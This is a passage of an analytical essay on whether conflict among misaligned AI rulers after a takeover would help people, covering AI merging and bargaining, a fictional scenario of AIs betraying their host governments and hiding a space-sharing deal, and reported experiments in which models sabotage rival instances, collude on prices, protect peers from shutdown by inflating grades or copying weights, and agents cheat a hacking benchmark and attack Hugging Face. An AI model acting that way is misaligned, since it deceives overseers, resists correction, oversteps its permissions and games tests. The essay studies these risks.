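The AIs would have to check the successor only once, while building it, and Dai thinks this is much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. They could also make it safe to go first by designing the successor so that, if only one AI handed over its property, the successor would act exactly as that AI would have acted.

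Dai assumes that each AI has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score for how much the AI wants it. The successor would maximize a weighted average of the two scores. In this invented example, the AIs disagree about what to build:

| Plan | First AI's score | Second AI's score | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the first AI wants | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
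| Some of both | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Only what the second AI wants | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

With equal weights, the successor builds some of what each AI wants, and each AI gets well over half of the highest score it could have got. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the successor builds only what the first AI wants. If the second AI could expect a score of 3 from fighting, it would refuse to merge on those terms. The AIs would therefore still have to bargain over the weights, even though merging removes the problem of enforcement.

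Dai concludes that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton. Dai's later post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* uses this to challenge Robin Hanson's suggestion that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots, much as retirees do in a foreign country. Hanson's suggestion depends on robots keeping the peace with people through the same laws they use among themselves, but AIs that kept the peace by merging would not need those laws. Dai also thinks AIs that obey people would be at a disadvantage. An AI that lets people shut it down could hardly merge with one that does not, because the merged AI would have to either allow shutdown or not. People's best ally, an aligned AI, might then be left out while its rivals combined.

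A common objection to merging is that neural networks may not have utility functions to average. Defenders reply in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* that AIs could still negotiate a compromise and build a successor that would follow it. They also expect AIs that improve themselves to end up with an explicit statement of their values, partly because it would make cooperation easier.

The reply assumes that AI rulers could reliably give a new AI the goals they had chosen. Misaligned AIs exist only because their developers tried to do this and failed. The AIs might be better at it than their developers, but each would also have to check that the other had not sabotaged the training. If the first AI rulers could not yet build a successor they trusted, they would remain divided for a time.

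### Needing each other

Rival AIs that cannot inspect each other may still depend on each other. If one ran all the chip factories and the other ran all the power plants, a war could ruin even the winner. Suppose each side would lose 0.5 from fighting instead of 0.1. The AI that is falling behind would then expect 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from fighting today, so it has nothing to gain by attacking before its rival grows stronger. After the shift, the stronger AI would expect only 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 from war, which leaves a wide range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting.

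This kind of peace requires no special technology, but it lasts only as long as the AIs need each other. Each AI would be tempted to build its own chip factories or power plants in secret, and would watch for signs that the other was doing so. Human workers would be part of this mutual dependence as long as nothing could replace them.

### When several deals look fair

Rivals who both want peace may still fail to agree on its terms. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that greater intelligence would not necessarily help. In the earlier example, the AIs would accept anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The first might have more chips, think shares should reflect computing power, and demand 0.58, while the second might think only an equal split is fair and demand 0.5. If both have committed to refusing offers they consider unfair, they go to war over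 a difference of 0.08, even though each would be better off accepting the other's terms.

Such a commitment can be sensible, since an AI known to accept any offer better than war would get only offers that were barely better. An AI might also learn the commitment in training or by imitating people. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites experiments in which Western students offered between 42 and 48 percent on average, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. People who grow up in different places learn different ideas of a decent offer, and AIs trained separately might too. The AIs might also disagree about which threats were bluffs.

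AI systems in a dispute could look for a neutral rule to settle it, but each possible rule would favor one side, so they would have to bargain over the rule. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes such disputes as incompatibility problems "all the way down." It says sufficiently reasonable AIs might talk until they found terms both could tolerate, but sees no guarantee that training would make them reasonable in this way. In the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war even though neither wanted it.

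Agreement may be easiest before anybody knows who will end up most powerful. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals that benefit everyone depend on shared uncertainty about the future. For example, two AIs with equal prospects might agree that whichever becomes more powerful will leave the other a fifth of the world. Once one is more powerful, it has no reason to offer this. AIs that could make binding agreements would therefore want to make them early, possibly before they took power, and people might then never face a divided ruling group.

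Rivals might also respond to uncertainty by attacking. *freeing thucydides* acknowledges that rapid change makes promises harder to trust, but expects higher stakes to push everyone toward negotiation. A commenter on the paper objects that as the stakes rise, the fear of losing could become intolerable and the situation end "in fire." The commenter thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves cooperation faster than it increases the danger that one side will take everything, but nobody has a good way of measuring either.

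### Who gets to negotiate

Even without clever code or joint successors, AI rulers might exclude people because they can talk to each other much faster. Suppose power plant workers offer to sabotage one AI on behalf of another, and need a week to agree on the offer, smuggle it out and hear back. At one message a second, the AIs can exchange about 600,000 messages in that week. The AI that received the offer hints at it to win a concession on some other matter. Its rival grows suspicious and strengthens its defenses, which makes the sabotage less valuable. Then the rival proposes something better than anything the workers could provide. By the time the workers get an answer, the two AIs have agreed on how to share the power plant.

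Two AI systems would not need to feel loyalty to each other to come to terms. European powers had fought one another for centuries, but in the late nineteenth century they divided most of Africa among themselves, largely by treaty and with little regard for what Africans wanted.

AIs might have better ways to communicate than words. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) suggests that they could share weights and embeddings, the lists of numbers in which a model represents ideas. It compares this to bacteria passing genes to one another, which can make a population more alike. Models from different developers might first need a way to translate, since they may represent the same idea with different numbers.

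Saint-Domingue is a serious difficulty for this argument. France, Spain and Britain had diplomats, a common political culture and long experience of making treaties with each other, none of which the rebels had. The three powers still went to war with each other and competed for the rebels' services. Faster talks could help two AIs find a deal that both preferred, but could not by themselves make a rising power's promises believable. The argument is much stronger if AIs can also bind themselves to keep their promises.

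People might be able to take part in the AIs' deals. *Agenda*, a research proposal about trading with partly misaligned AIs, notes that a fair deal may require each side to reveal secrets, which the other could exploit after leaving the talks. It suggests a "negotiation box," a secure setting in which two AI delegates, each trusted by its own side, would bargain. Another commenter on *freeing thucydides* regards deals as one of the most likely ways for people to get most of what they want from the future. Both ideas are more promising before a takeover, because people under AI rule would have trouble building a delegate that their rulers had not tampered with.

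People would also have less to bargain with. *freeing thucydides* observes that a settlement serves whoever holds power when the parties make it. If AI rulers would lose a tenth of everything they had in a general strike, they should be willing to give up as much as a tenth to avoid it, whether or not they were at peace with each other. But if they were at peace, people could no longer gain anything extra by helping one AI against another.

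### Two bargains in an imagined 2027

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), AI Futures Project's variation on its AI 2027 scenario, puts several of these mechanisms into a story. The story shows how such bargains could work, but it is not evidence that they would.

An American company's AI, Agent-4, is misaligned and expects its developers to find out. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights. The leading Chinese AI, Deep-1, is also misaligned and is supposed to study the stolen copy, but secretly makes contact with it instead. The two carry out something like a corporate merger, mixing hundreds of thousands of their instances throughout the Chinese company. Neither can seize power alone, so neither gains by betraying the other. With Agent-4's help, Deep-1 improves so much that the company renames it Deep-2.

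Both countries soon stop running Agent-4, but it escapes, publishes its own weights and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen accept. Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control of many weapons, though they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent. They also know that Elara-3, an aligned American AI with far more computing power, will soon be much more capable than they are.

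Like the weaker AI in the bargaining example, they have a reason to fight before it is too late. They threaten to fight, but offer Elara-3 a deal in which it can do as it likes with the Earth if the three AIs share the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50 percent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 holds the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies.

The misaligned AIs would probably have lost a war, yet they get three-quarters of space because Elara-3 cares about the people who would die. If, for example, Elara-3 has a 0.7 chance of winning but considers the destruction as bad as losing half of space, it values war at 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and prefers to settle for a quarter of space, which it values at 0.25.

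To enforce the deal, the three AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, which must run on most of the world's AI chips. Making suitable chips takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. The public hears only about an arms control treaty. Elara-3 tells the White House about the division of space, but the other two hide it from the governments that host them. China's government later falls, having learned too late that Deep-2 had betrayed it.

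The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the deal could have collapsed into a world war, and that it followed the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo says the events feel a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things happen quite often in the group's war games. The story's main writer tried an ending without Consensus-1 but ran into problems, and wonders whether they reflect a lack of imagination or something real about the situation.

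People benefit from the rivalry in this story, mainly because a strong AI is on their side. They also have more power than they realize. The robot economy has barely begun when the AIs make their deal, so human workers presumably still do much of the work of making the chips for Consensus-1, and human inspectors guard the data centers until the chips are ready. The workers and inspectors believe they are enforcing an ordinary treaty. If they had known about the secret terms, they could have stopped work before the AIs had a way to hold one another to the deal.

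## The view that people would gain little from rivalry among AI rulers

People might gain nothing from conflict among AI rulers, even if the rulers never settle it. On this view, competition leaves each ruler with less to spare for people, and wars between rulers kill people without freeing them. Many human rulers have fought each other for generations without losing control of their subjects.

### Competition without a coup

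The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how people could lose control to AI systems that never plot against them. In Critch's story, companies hand management decisions to software, and the most automated companies get ahead because they close deals faster. Automated builders, utilities and manufacturers trade more and more with one another, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Company boards can no longer tell whether their firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time the public is certain of the danger, the factories are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need.

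Nobody in the story wants this, but each board lets its automated chief executive act faster and with fewer checks because rival boards are doing the same. Critch argues more generally that a system that aims only to acquire more resources tends to outgrow one that spends some of its resources on people.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied that the AIs in the story must already be misaligned. An AI that truly worked for its shareholders could invest as efficiently as any competitor and spend the proceeds on them later. It would also warn its board of a looming disaster. Christiano thinks preserving human values would require giving up very little, even over cosmic timescales. Critch accepts this for the long run but expects systems that ignore people to gain an early lead. Christiano's objection is strong if the AIs are aligned, but it offers little reassurance about AI rulers,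 most of whom would be misaligned and would not be saving anything for people.

Suppose two AI rulers start out equal, and each can grow by 50 percent a year if it reinvests everything. One of them gives a fifth of its gains to the people in its territory, so it grows by only 40 percent a year. After ten years it is half the size of its rival. Competition would not stop a ruler from feeding workers it needs, such as line crews, because keeping them fit would pay for itself. But it would discourage anything more generous, including feeding people who did no useful work.

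*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models competition among variants of AI that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Variants that leave people a share lose ground to variants that leave them nothing, unless the selfish ones are punished heavily enough. If the generous variants leave people 10 percent of their resources, the expected penalty for selfishness has to be at least 10 percent. If 30 percent of the selfish variants were caught and lost a quarter of their resources, the expected penalty would be only 7.5 percent. Developers and regulators could impose such penalties while people govern, but only other AIs could do so under AI rulers.

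Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people out of the economy and the state even if no AI seizes power. Companies that insist on close human oversight become too slow to compete, and governments automate their armies and offices for fear of falling behind others. States have had reason to educate citizens and give them rights because they needed citizens' taxes, labor and military service. Governments funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less, and a government funded by AI profits could need them and answer to them even less. In the worst case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people go without necessities while the economy booms.

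On this account, division among companies and states is one of the things that harm people, and division among AI rulers could harm them too. An AI ruler at war would want robots to replace any workers its rival might bribe, so rivalry could shorten the period in which rulers depend on human labor. The fighting might also destroy the factories that make the robots, which would lengthen that period.

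### People as bystanders

War between AI rulers could kill a great many people neither side meant to kill. An AI that knocked out its rival's power supply, for example, would also cut off the water to nearby towns. The Thirty Years' War divided the princes of Germany from 1618 to 1648. Peasants in Upper Austria revolted during the war and lost, and by its end hunger, disease and soldiers had killed perhaps a fifth or more of the Holy Roman Empire's population.

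Human armies have sometimes limited their wars, for example by not using nuclear weapons. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein explains this using the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of focal points. Enemies who cannot negotiate look for conspicuous limits, such as a coastline, that each expects the other to respect. Goldstein thinks people and AIs at war would have trouble finding any, because such limits depend on the two sides being similar. Two human armies can each spare the other's cities in return for their own, but an AI may have no cities or civilians for people to spare.

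Two AIs at war would have similar things to lose, but that might not protect people. They could agree to spare each other's data centers and fight over everything else. While both depended on human labor, each would have workers to lose, so they might well agree to leave power plant crews alone, though that would do less to protect children and the old.

### Conquerors who fought each other

In an exchange with Robin Hanson, Daniel Kokotajlo compared AI systems to the European powers, which colonized other peoples while constantly fighting one another. Kokotajlo imagines a Native American who advises his people to sign treaties, join alliances and rely on the balance of power that keeps the peace among Europeans. Kokotajlo thinks this advice would have been disastrous. AIs might likewise compete furiously, or even go to war, and still cut people out of any deal they reached, as Europeans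 often did with their native allies.

The British conquest of India fits this view well. In the 1740s and 1750s the British and French trading companies fought each other in southern India, and each backed its own candidate to rule the Carnatic, a state on the southeast coast. The British candidate, Muhammad Ali, won. He owed the British so much for their help that he gradually lost control of his revenues, and in 1801 the British company annexed the state. Rivalry with France brought more European soldiers to India and gave each company a reason to take territory before the other did, rather than slowing the conquest.

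Old enemies could also join forces when it suited them. Britain and France fought together against China from 1857 to 1860. In 1900 eight powers sent troops to put down the Boxer Rebellion there, including Russia and Japan, which were at war with each other four years later.

However, colonizers had a home country that their subjects could not reach and that ran mostly on the labor of its own workers. AI rulers who depended on human labor would have no such refuge. Egypt under the Mamluks is a closer comparison in this respect, because its rulers lived among the people who fed them.

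The Mamluks were soldiers whom the sultans of Egypt bought abroad as boys, trained for years and then freed. In 1250 they killed the sultan and took power. They held it for 267 years, although they hardly ever stopped quarreling. Sultans lasted less than six years on average, and each new one replaced his predecessor's senior men with his own. In 1253 Arab tribes in Egypt revolted because they objected to being ruled by former slaves. The Mamluks' leader, Aybak, was already at odds with a powerful commander named Aqtay, but he still sent Aqtay's horsemen against the rebels. They crushed the revolt, and the next year Aybak had Aqtay murdered. The regime survived the Black Death, which made peasants scarce, and fell to an Ottoman army in 1517.

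Mamluk factions in Egypt needed peasants to grow food but not to fight. A leader who wanted more soldiers could buy more boys, who arrived with no family there and depended entirely on him. The powers in Saint-Domingue, by contrast, recruited black rebels because fever was killing their own troops. An AI ruler that could make more copies of itself and more drones would be in the Mamluks' position. It might fight its rivals for centuries without needing to arm the people who worked for it.

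### Playing France against Britain

Some native nations of North America gained much more from rivalry between European powers than Kokotajlo's comparison suggests. In 1701 the Iroquois Confederacy, whose homeland lay south of Lake Ontario, made peace with the French at Montreal and a treaty with the English at Albany, then tried to stay neutral. For half a century both sides courted it with gifts and trade, and both had to worry that seizing its land would drive it to the enemy. The Creeks, in what are now Georgia and Alabama, bargained similarly with Britain, France and Spain.

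These nations had their own land, governments and warriors, so they could do real damage to whichever side they turned against. But much of what they gained was favorable treatment that the Europeans could withdraw. They had also come to rely on European gunpowder for hunting.

The British conquered Canada in 1760, and in 1763 France gave up its claims on the mainland. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, saw no more need for gifts and cut them back, including gunpowder. Pontiac, an Ottawa leader, and his allies went to war and captured eight British forts, hoping the French would return, but they never did. The British government was worried enough to forbid settlement west of the Appalachians, but settlers moved in anyway. In 1768 the Iroquois sold Britain a huge tract south of the Ohio River that the Shawnees and others used for hunting.

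The next division among the colonizers was disastrous for the Iroquois. Most of them sided with Britain in the American Revolution, and in 1779 an American army burned some forty of their towns. When Britain made peace in 1783, it gave their country to the United States in a treaty that did not mention them. British officers went on encouraging native resistance around the Great Lakes. But in 1794, when warriors fleeing a defeat by the Americans reached a British fort, its commander kept the gates shut because he did not want to start a war.

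The Iroquois benefited from two generations of good terms and would probably have lost their land sooner without them. But those terms depended on both rivals staying in the contest, and the Iroquois had no way to keep France in it.

### What people would need in order to use a split

People would first have to know that their rulers were divided. The leaders of the 1791 revolt could follow their masters' politics because they worked among them. AI rulers might quarrel in messages that no human could read. People would notice a war, but a struggle over which AI controlled a power company could look like a routine software update. An AI that wanted people's help against a rival could tell them about the quarrel, but a ruler could also invent one to find out who was willing to rebel.

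To take advantage of a rivalry among AI rulers, workers would have to organize without being caught. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to let a state predict unrest and shut it down before it puts any pressure on the government. A rival AI might give workers a secure way to talk, but it could read their plans and might reveal them to the other side as part of a settlement.

People would gain much from rivalry among AI rulers only if their work were also hard to replace. Mohseni shows how much this limits their gains. If an AI could produce 30 percent as much without people as with them, two AIs bidding for the same workforce would raise the workers' share until the winner did no better than the loser, which happens at 70 percent of all resources. If an AI could produce 95 percent as much without people, the bidding would stop at 5 percent, no matter how many AIs were bidding.

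Whether that share is enough depends on how much people need. In Mohseni's example formula, if AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands, people need a fifth of them to live as well as they did before AI. A share of 70 percent would leave them far better off than before, and 5 percent would leave them much worse off. More rivals can raise the price of human help, but only up to what the help is worth to them, which falls as machines improve.

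The bidding also depends on people bargaining as a single party. Mohseni proves that if an AI can get the same help from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have without a deal. Suppose two AIs each need one repair crew, and three equally good crews are available. The crew without a job will offer to work for less, and the others will have to match it. Calculations that give people a third of the power in a contest with two AIs also treat people as a single party. Workers under surveillance and scattered across rival territories might find it harder to act together than their rulers did.

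Mohseni's model allows a small group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the only factory for an essential machine, to prosper while most people fall below their old standard of living. The maroons of Jamaica, who won their own freedom and then returned runaways, got similar terms.

### Soldiers who cannot desert

Rulers have always depended on soldiers who could refuse to fire. In early 1917 the Russian government ordered troops in Petrograd to shoot at crowds. Some did, but the next day regiments began to mutiny, and the tsar gave up his throne within the week. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the possibility of mutiny restrains even dictators, because a government cannot safely mistreat the population that supplies its soldiers and police. Automated weapons would remove this restraint.

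Drones would remove much of what made divisions among masters useful to the ruled. Rivals in Saint-Domingue gave slaves guns and military training, and Toussaint Louverture could change sides and take thousands of soldiers with him. If AI rulers fought with drones, neither side would need to arm people. An AI that wanted to take control of its rival's drones would try to break into their software, which would leave people no better armed.

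The drones would still need parts and repairs, so mechanics could sabotage them for as long as AI rulers depended on human labor. But sabotage works more slowly than mutiny. The Petrograd garrison went over to the crowds within days, while a ruler with a warehouse full of drones could keep fighting for months after its mechanics walked out. People would have more power over rulers who still used human guards, and an AI that took over before it had many robots would probably need them.

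### Promises between people and AIs

People would help a rival that offered them freedom in return only if they believed the offer. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) why people and AIs might not believe each other. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would gain from peace. An AI ruler tempted to break a pact with another is in the same position.

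Salib and Goldstein consider a world in which people still own AIs and might promise not to switch them off. They doubt that people would keep such promises, because people would have to give up whatever the AI gained, and the more generous the promise, the more they would gain by breaking it. The same reasoning applies to an AI ruler that promised its workers freedom after a war. Keeping its word would mean giving up their forced labor just when it no longer needed their loyalty. The powers that armed slaves in Saint-Domingue faced the same temptation and often broke their promises.

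As a remedy, Salib and Goldstein propose small, repeated trades, such as computing power in exchange for a medical cure. Cheating on one trade gains little and puts all the later ones at risk. They want the law to let AIs make contracts and own property so that these trades can begin. People under AI rulers could not count on courts, but they could ask for goods in advance and in small amounts. A crew that sabotaged a rival's substation in return for a week's food and batteries would lose at most those supplies if its patron cheated.

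This works only while the trade is worth keeping up. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell even if AIs become better than people at every task, because an AI's time might be too valuable to spend on maintaining servers. They accept that an all-powerful AI would have no reason to trade with people or to avoid a fight with them. Mohseni is less hopeful about the period before AIs become that powerful. People who are worth employing add something to what an AI can produce, but perhaps less than they need to live as well as before.

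Goldstein adds that people cannot trust a bargain with AIs that will soon be much stronger. People would also struggle to judge which AI was likely to win a war, because tests of AI abilities are a poor guide to fighting strength and there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. So workers might take great risks for a patron that was about to lose.

Some researchers want people to start making deals with AIs now or soon, before any takeover. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned AIs that are too weak to seize power. In return, the AIs would reveal their misalignment and help stop later, more dangerous AIs. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) describes deals in which AIs agree to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. People would pay them afterward, once they had checked that the AIs had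 complied and would spend the money acceptably.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives the example of an AI that its developer has withdrawn from use. In return for some resources in the future, the AI could reveal where its instances had secretly sabotaged safety research. The paper favors deals that both sides can check soon, because people's long-term promises are doubtful. An AI company cannot make promises on behalf of its government, let alone future generations.

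In all these proposals, people hold the resources and the AI risks being cheated. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that an AI is vulnerable in such talks because people control so much of what it sees and remembers. AI rulers that ran the communication networks would have a similar advantage over people. *Making deals with early schemers* predicts that AIs strong enough to take over would turn such offers down.

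One reason for these deals might still apply after a takeover. Early misaligned AIs have cause to fear later ones, and an AI ruler that expected a newer model to replace it would have the same cause. People who could delay the newer model's data center would have something to offer that ruler.

### What a short bid can leave behind

Those who expect openings can reply that even a brief rivalry and a dishonest patron could help people if they used the rivalry to get something they could keep. Thebes dominated Greece for only about a decade after it freed Messenia, but the Messenians stayed free for much longer, partly because Thebes had helped them build a city with some of the strongest walls in Greece. The Iroquois, by contrast, had received much of their payment in gifts that stopped when France left.

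A switch that could shut down a data center might give people under AI rulers the kind of leverage that walls once gave. Mohseni advises people to secure binding terms while they still have leverage, since later terms will reflect the AIs' greater strength. A week in which AI rulers bid desperately for people's help during their first war could therefore gain people more than decades of rivalry after machines had taken over the work.

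But an off switch is the sort of protection that AIs would be most reluctant to give people. Goldstein points out that a bargain over an off switch is hard to strike because the bargain itself shifts power, much as two armies cannot easily split a hilltop that commands the country around it. A ruler that was winning would have no reason to hand over a switch, but one about to lose everything might, as France freed the slaves of Saint-Domingue when it was close to losing the colony. Because that ruler might not survive to keep its promises, people would have to get the switch before they helped it.

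## How current AI systems treat one another

The most direct evidence of how AI systems treat one another comes from systems that weren't trying to rule anyone. Researchers have watched them fight over a server, fix prices, protect one another from shutdown and organize themselves by the hundred. Nobody has seen an AI ruler close to losing a war, so nobody can check whether one would give people an off switch.

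### Three instances and one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company set three instances of one of its Claude models to work on the same program. Each had orders to rewrite the program in a different programming language, so at most one could carry out its orders. At first, none knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

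All the models soon assumed that the other instances were getting in their way on purpose, and began to sabotage them. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another's accounts and disguised their own work as a rival's. Some fights ended by force, when one instance locked out the rest, and others ended when all but one gave up or all three agreed to a truce. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still going when time ran out.

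These instances had identical training but fought because their orders conflicted. This is evidence against the idea that AI rulers running on one model would automatically be united.

The truces are evidence that AI systems would come to terms, but weaker evidence than the 98 percent figure suggests. In many of them, the instances worked out that the others were following different orders and meant no harm. They apologized in writing, undid their sabotage and asked for a human to step in. AI rulers would have no human superior to ask. If their goals really were incompatible, learning what the others wanted would confirm the conflict instead of clearing up a misunderstanding.

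Mythos-class models also often locked the others out first and agreed to a truce afterward. An AI ruler that had disarmed its rivals would have little reason to let them back in. The truces probably came more from Anthropic's training than from the kind of bargaining that could keep peace between selfish rulers.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the instances held a contest to see which programming language made the program run best. The instance working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and warned itself not to be caught "metric shopping." The losers could have gone on fighting, but they kept their word and gave up the program, along with their users' orders. In theory, rivals should not trust such a contest, because a loser who is still strong can attack anyway.

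### Colluding, and failing together

Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each was told to make as much profit as it could. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

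An agent that cuts its price wins extra customers only until the others see the price list and cut theirs too, so undercutting gains it little. Drexler thought collusion would be harder if AI systems could communicate only through a few limited channels, but here a price list was enough for the agents to collude. However, the agents met repeatedly and could see what the others had done, conditions that Drexler says make collusion easier.

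This may be the worst of Anthropic's results for people who hope to profit from rivalry. Mohseni's calculation that two AIs could bid the workers' share up to 70 percent assumes that they bid against each other. AI rulers might hold wages down as these sellers held prices up, without a treaty or even a conversation. Holding back from war is harder, because a ruler that trusts its rival might lose everything in one attack, whereas a seller that loses one round can recover in the next. Two AI rulers could therefore arm against each other for years while paying their workers the same low wage.

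Agents built on the same model also made the same mistakes at the same time. Anthropic had them play a repeated game in which each player does better by betraying the other. The agents could talk to one another, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another, which lowered everyone's score. They did this even though, in theory, exact copies should keep a pact because each can expect the other to choose as it does.

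In another experiment, agents that had to share a queue for computing jobs flooded it with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. If AI rulers used one model to manage every power grid, they might make the same error everywhere at once, which could weaken their control even if they had no quarrel with one another.

The newest models were usually better at working as a group. In one test, each of four agents held facts that the others lacked, and the group had to choose between two options. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. In another test, an agent relied on four informants, one of whom sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept making the right decision about 85 percent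 of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. AI rulers that were good at spotting liars would find it easier to make deals with their rivals, and workers would have more trouble using false reports to set them against each other.

But better models did not always work together more closely. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents made many conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by each keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still combined most of their work. Anthropic concludes that coordination does not emerge naturally from greater intelligence. AI systems strong enough to seize power might therefore still be poor at governing together.

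### Protecting another model from shutdown

Cooperation among AI systems would matter more if they also took one another's side against people. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models: GPT 5.2, two Gemini 3 models, two Claude models, and the Chinese models GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each acted as an office assistant at an invented company. In some scenarios it had to grade another AI agent whose results were poor, and under company rules a low enough grade would lead to that agent's shutdown. In others it had to clear out a server that held the other agent's weights.

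The model also had a record of its past dealings with the other agent, which the researchers called its peer. The record described games that depended on trust and gave the peer a score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Nobody told the model to protect the peer. All eight models did so in some runs, by inflating grades, switching off the shutdown setting, behaving well only when they thought somebody was watching, or copying the peer's weights to another server. They protected cooperative peers most often, at rates of up to 99 percent, but sometimes protected peers they recognized as uncooperative.

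By default, the peer carried the same model name, so "Gemini Agent 1" was deciding the fate of "Gemini Agent 2." Models from several developers each protected a peer that looked like another instance of themselves. The finding is therefore weaker evidence that AI systems would stand together than it first appears. It leaves open whether a Google model would take the same risks for one from OpenAI, which is closer to what a coalition of rival AI rulers would require.

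AI systems may protect people as they protect one another. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the tests on five of the eight models and then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this comparison protected the human about as often as the AI. If that holds more widely, the models were being loyal to a good colleague, human or AI, and the result does little to support the idea that AI systems side together against people. It slightly supports the view that people could find allies among AI systems. But bending a rule to save one employee's job is a much smaller step than arming a workforce against a rival.

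The replication confirmed that models protected cooperative peers more, but it reproduced the original rates less closely. Its figures for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Google had changed the model.

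The newer Kimi K3 also protected peers, and usually acknowledged in its written reasoning that this went against its instructions. The results don't clearly show that more capable models protect peers more. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected peers less than smaller ones. More time to reason made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more, but made GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protect them less.

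Critics have questioned whether the models were actually motivated to protect their peers. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes Google DeepMind research on earlier experiments in which models resisted their own shutdown. DeepMind traced much of that resistance to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer study, told Fortune that the study's prompts did not mention protecting a peer. AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* reports that other critics suspect the models recognized that the test was artificial. The same article quotes Yujin Potter as saying, "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation."

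A follow-up by the same group, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, moved the test into ordinary programming tools with working servers. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro saved its peer's weights from deletion and then told the user, giving the peer's high trust score as its reason. A conspirator would presumably have kept this quiet, so the behavior seems closer to a misplaced sense of duty than to a plan. It is unclear whether an AI that stood to gain from its peer's shutdown would do the same.

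### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a large scale without anyone planning it. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant each to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what followed for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

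The test's makers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its targets could not be beaten in the required way. Agents assigned these targets began looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of July 8, one of them left a request for help where other agents could find it, and within hours more than 50 were posting. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the attackers were trying to learn how the test was scored.

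About 95 percent of the agents were instances of one unreleased OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident therefore shows what instances of closely related models do together, but not whether systems from rival developers would do the same.

The agents quickly divided the work among themselves. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more time left. The newcomer decided to delegate rather than "own everything," and sent out hundreds of assignments. While it was active, these made up about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that started with the newcomer.

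Several other agents took the lead in the attack and sorted volunteers into specialties. The agents also developed rules about who owned a shared file and who could call a halt. Once, when an owner stopped answering, a teammate looked up how others had handled a similar case, announced a countdown so that anyone could object, and then took over the job. The owner thanked the teammate when it came back.

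Some agents volunteered for experiments that would help the group but might crash their own runs or make them fail their tasks, and a number of runs did end this way. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents with little time left. One agent promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, saying the results would save "hundreds," and the first agent apparently went ahead.

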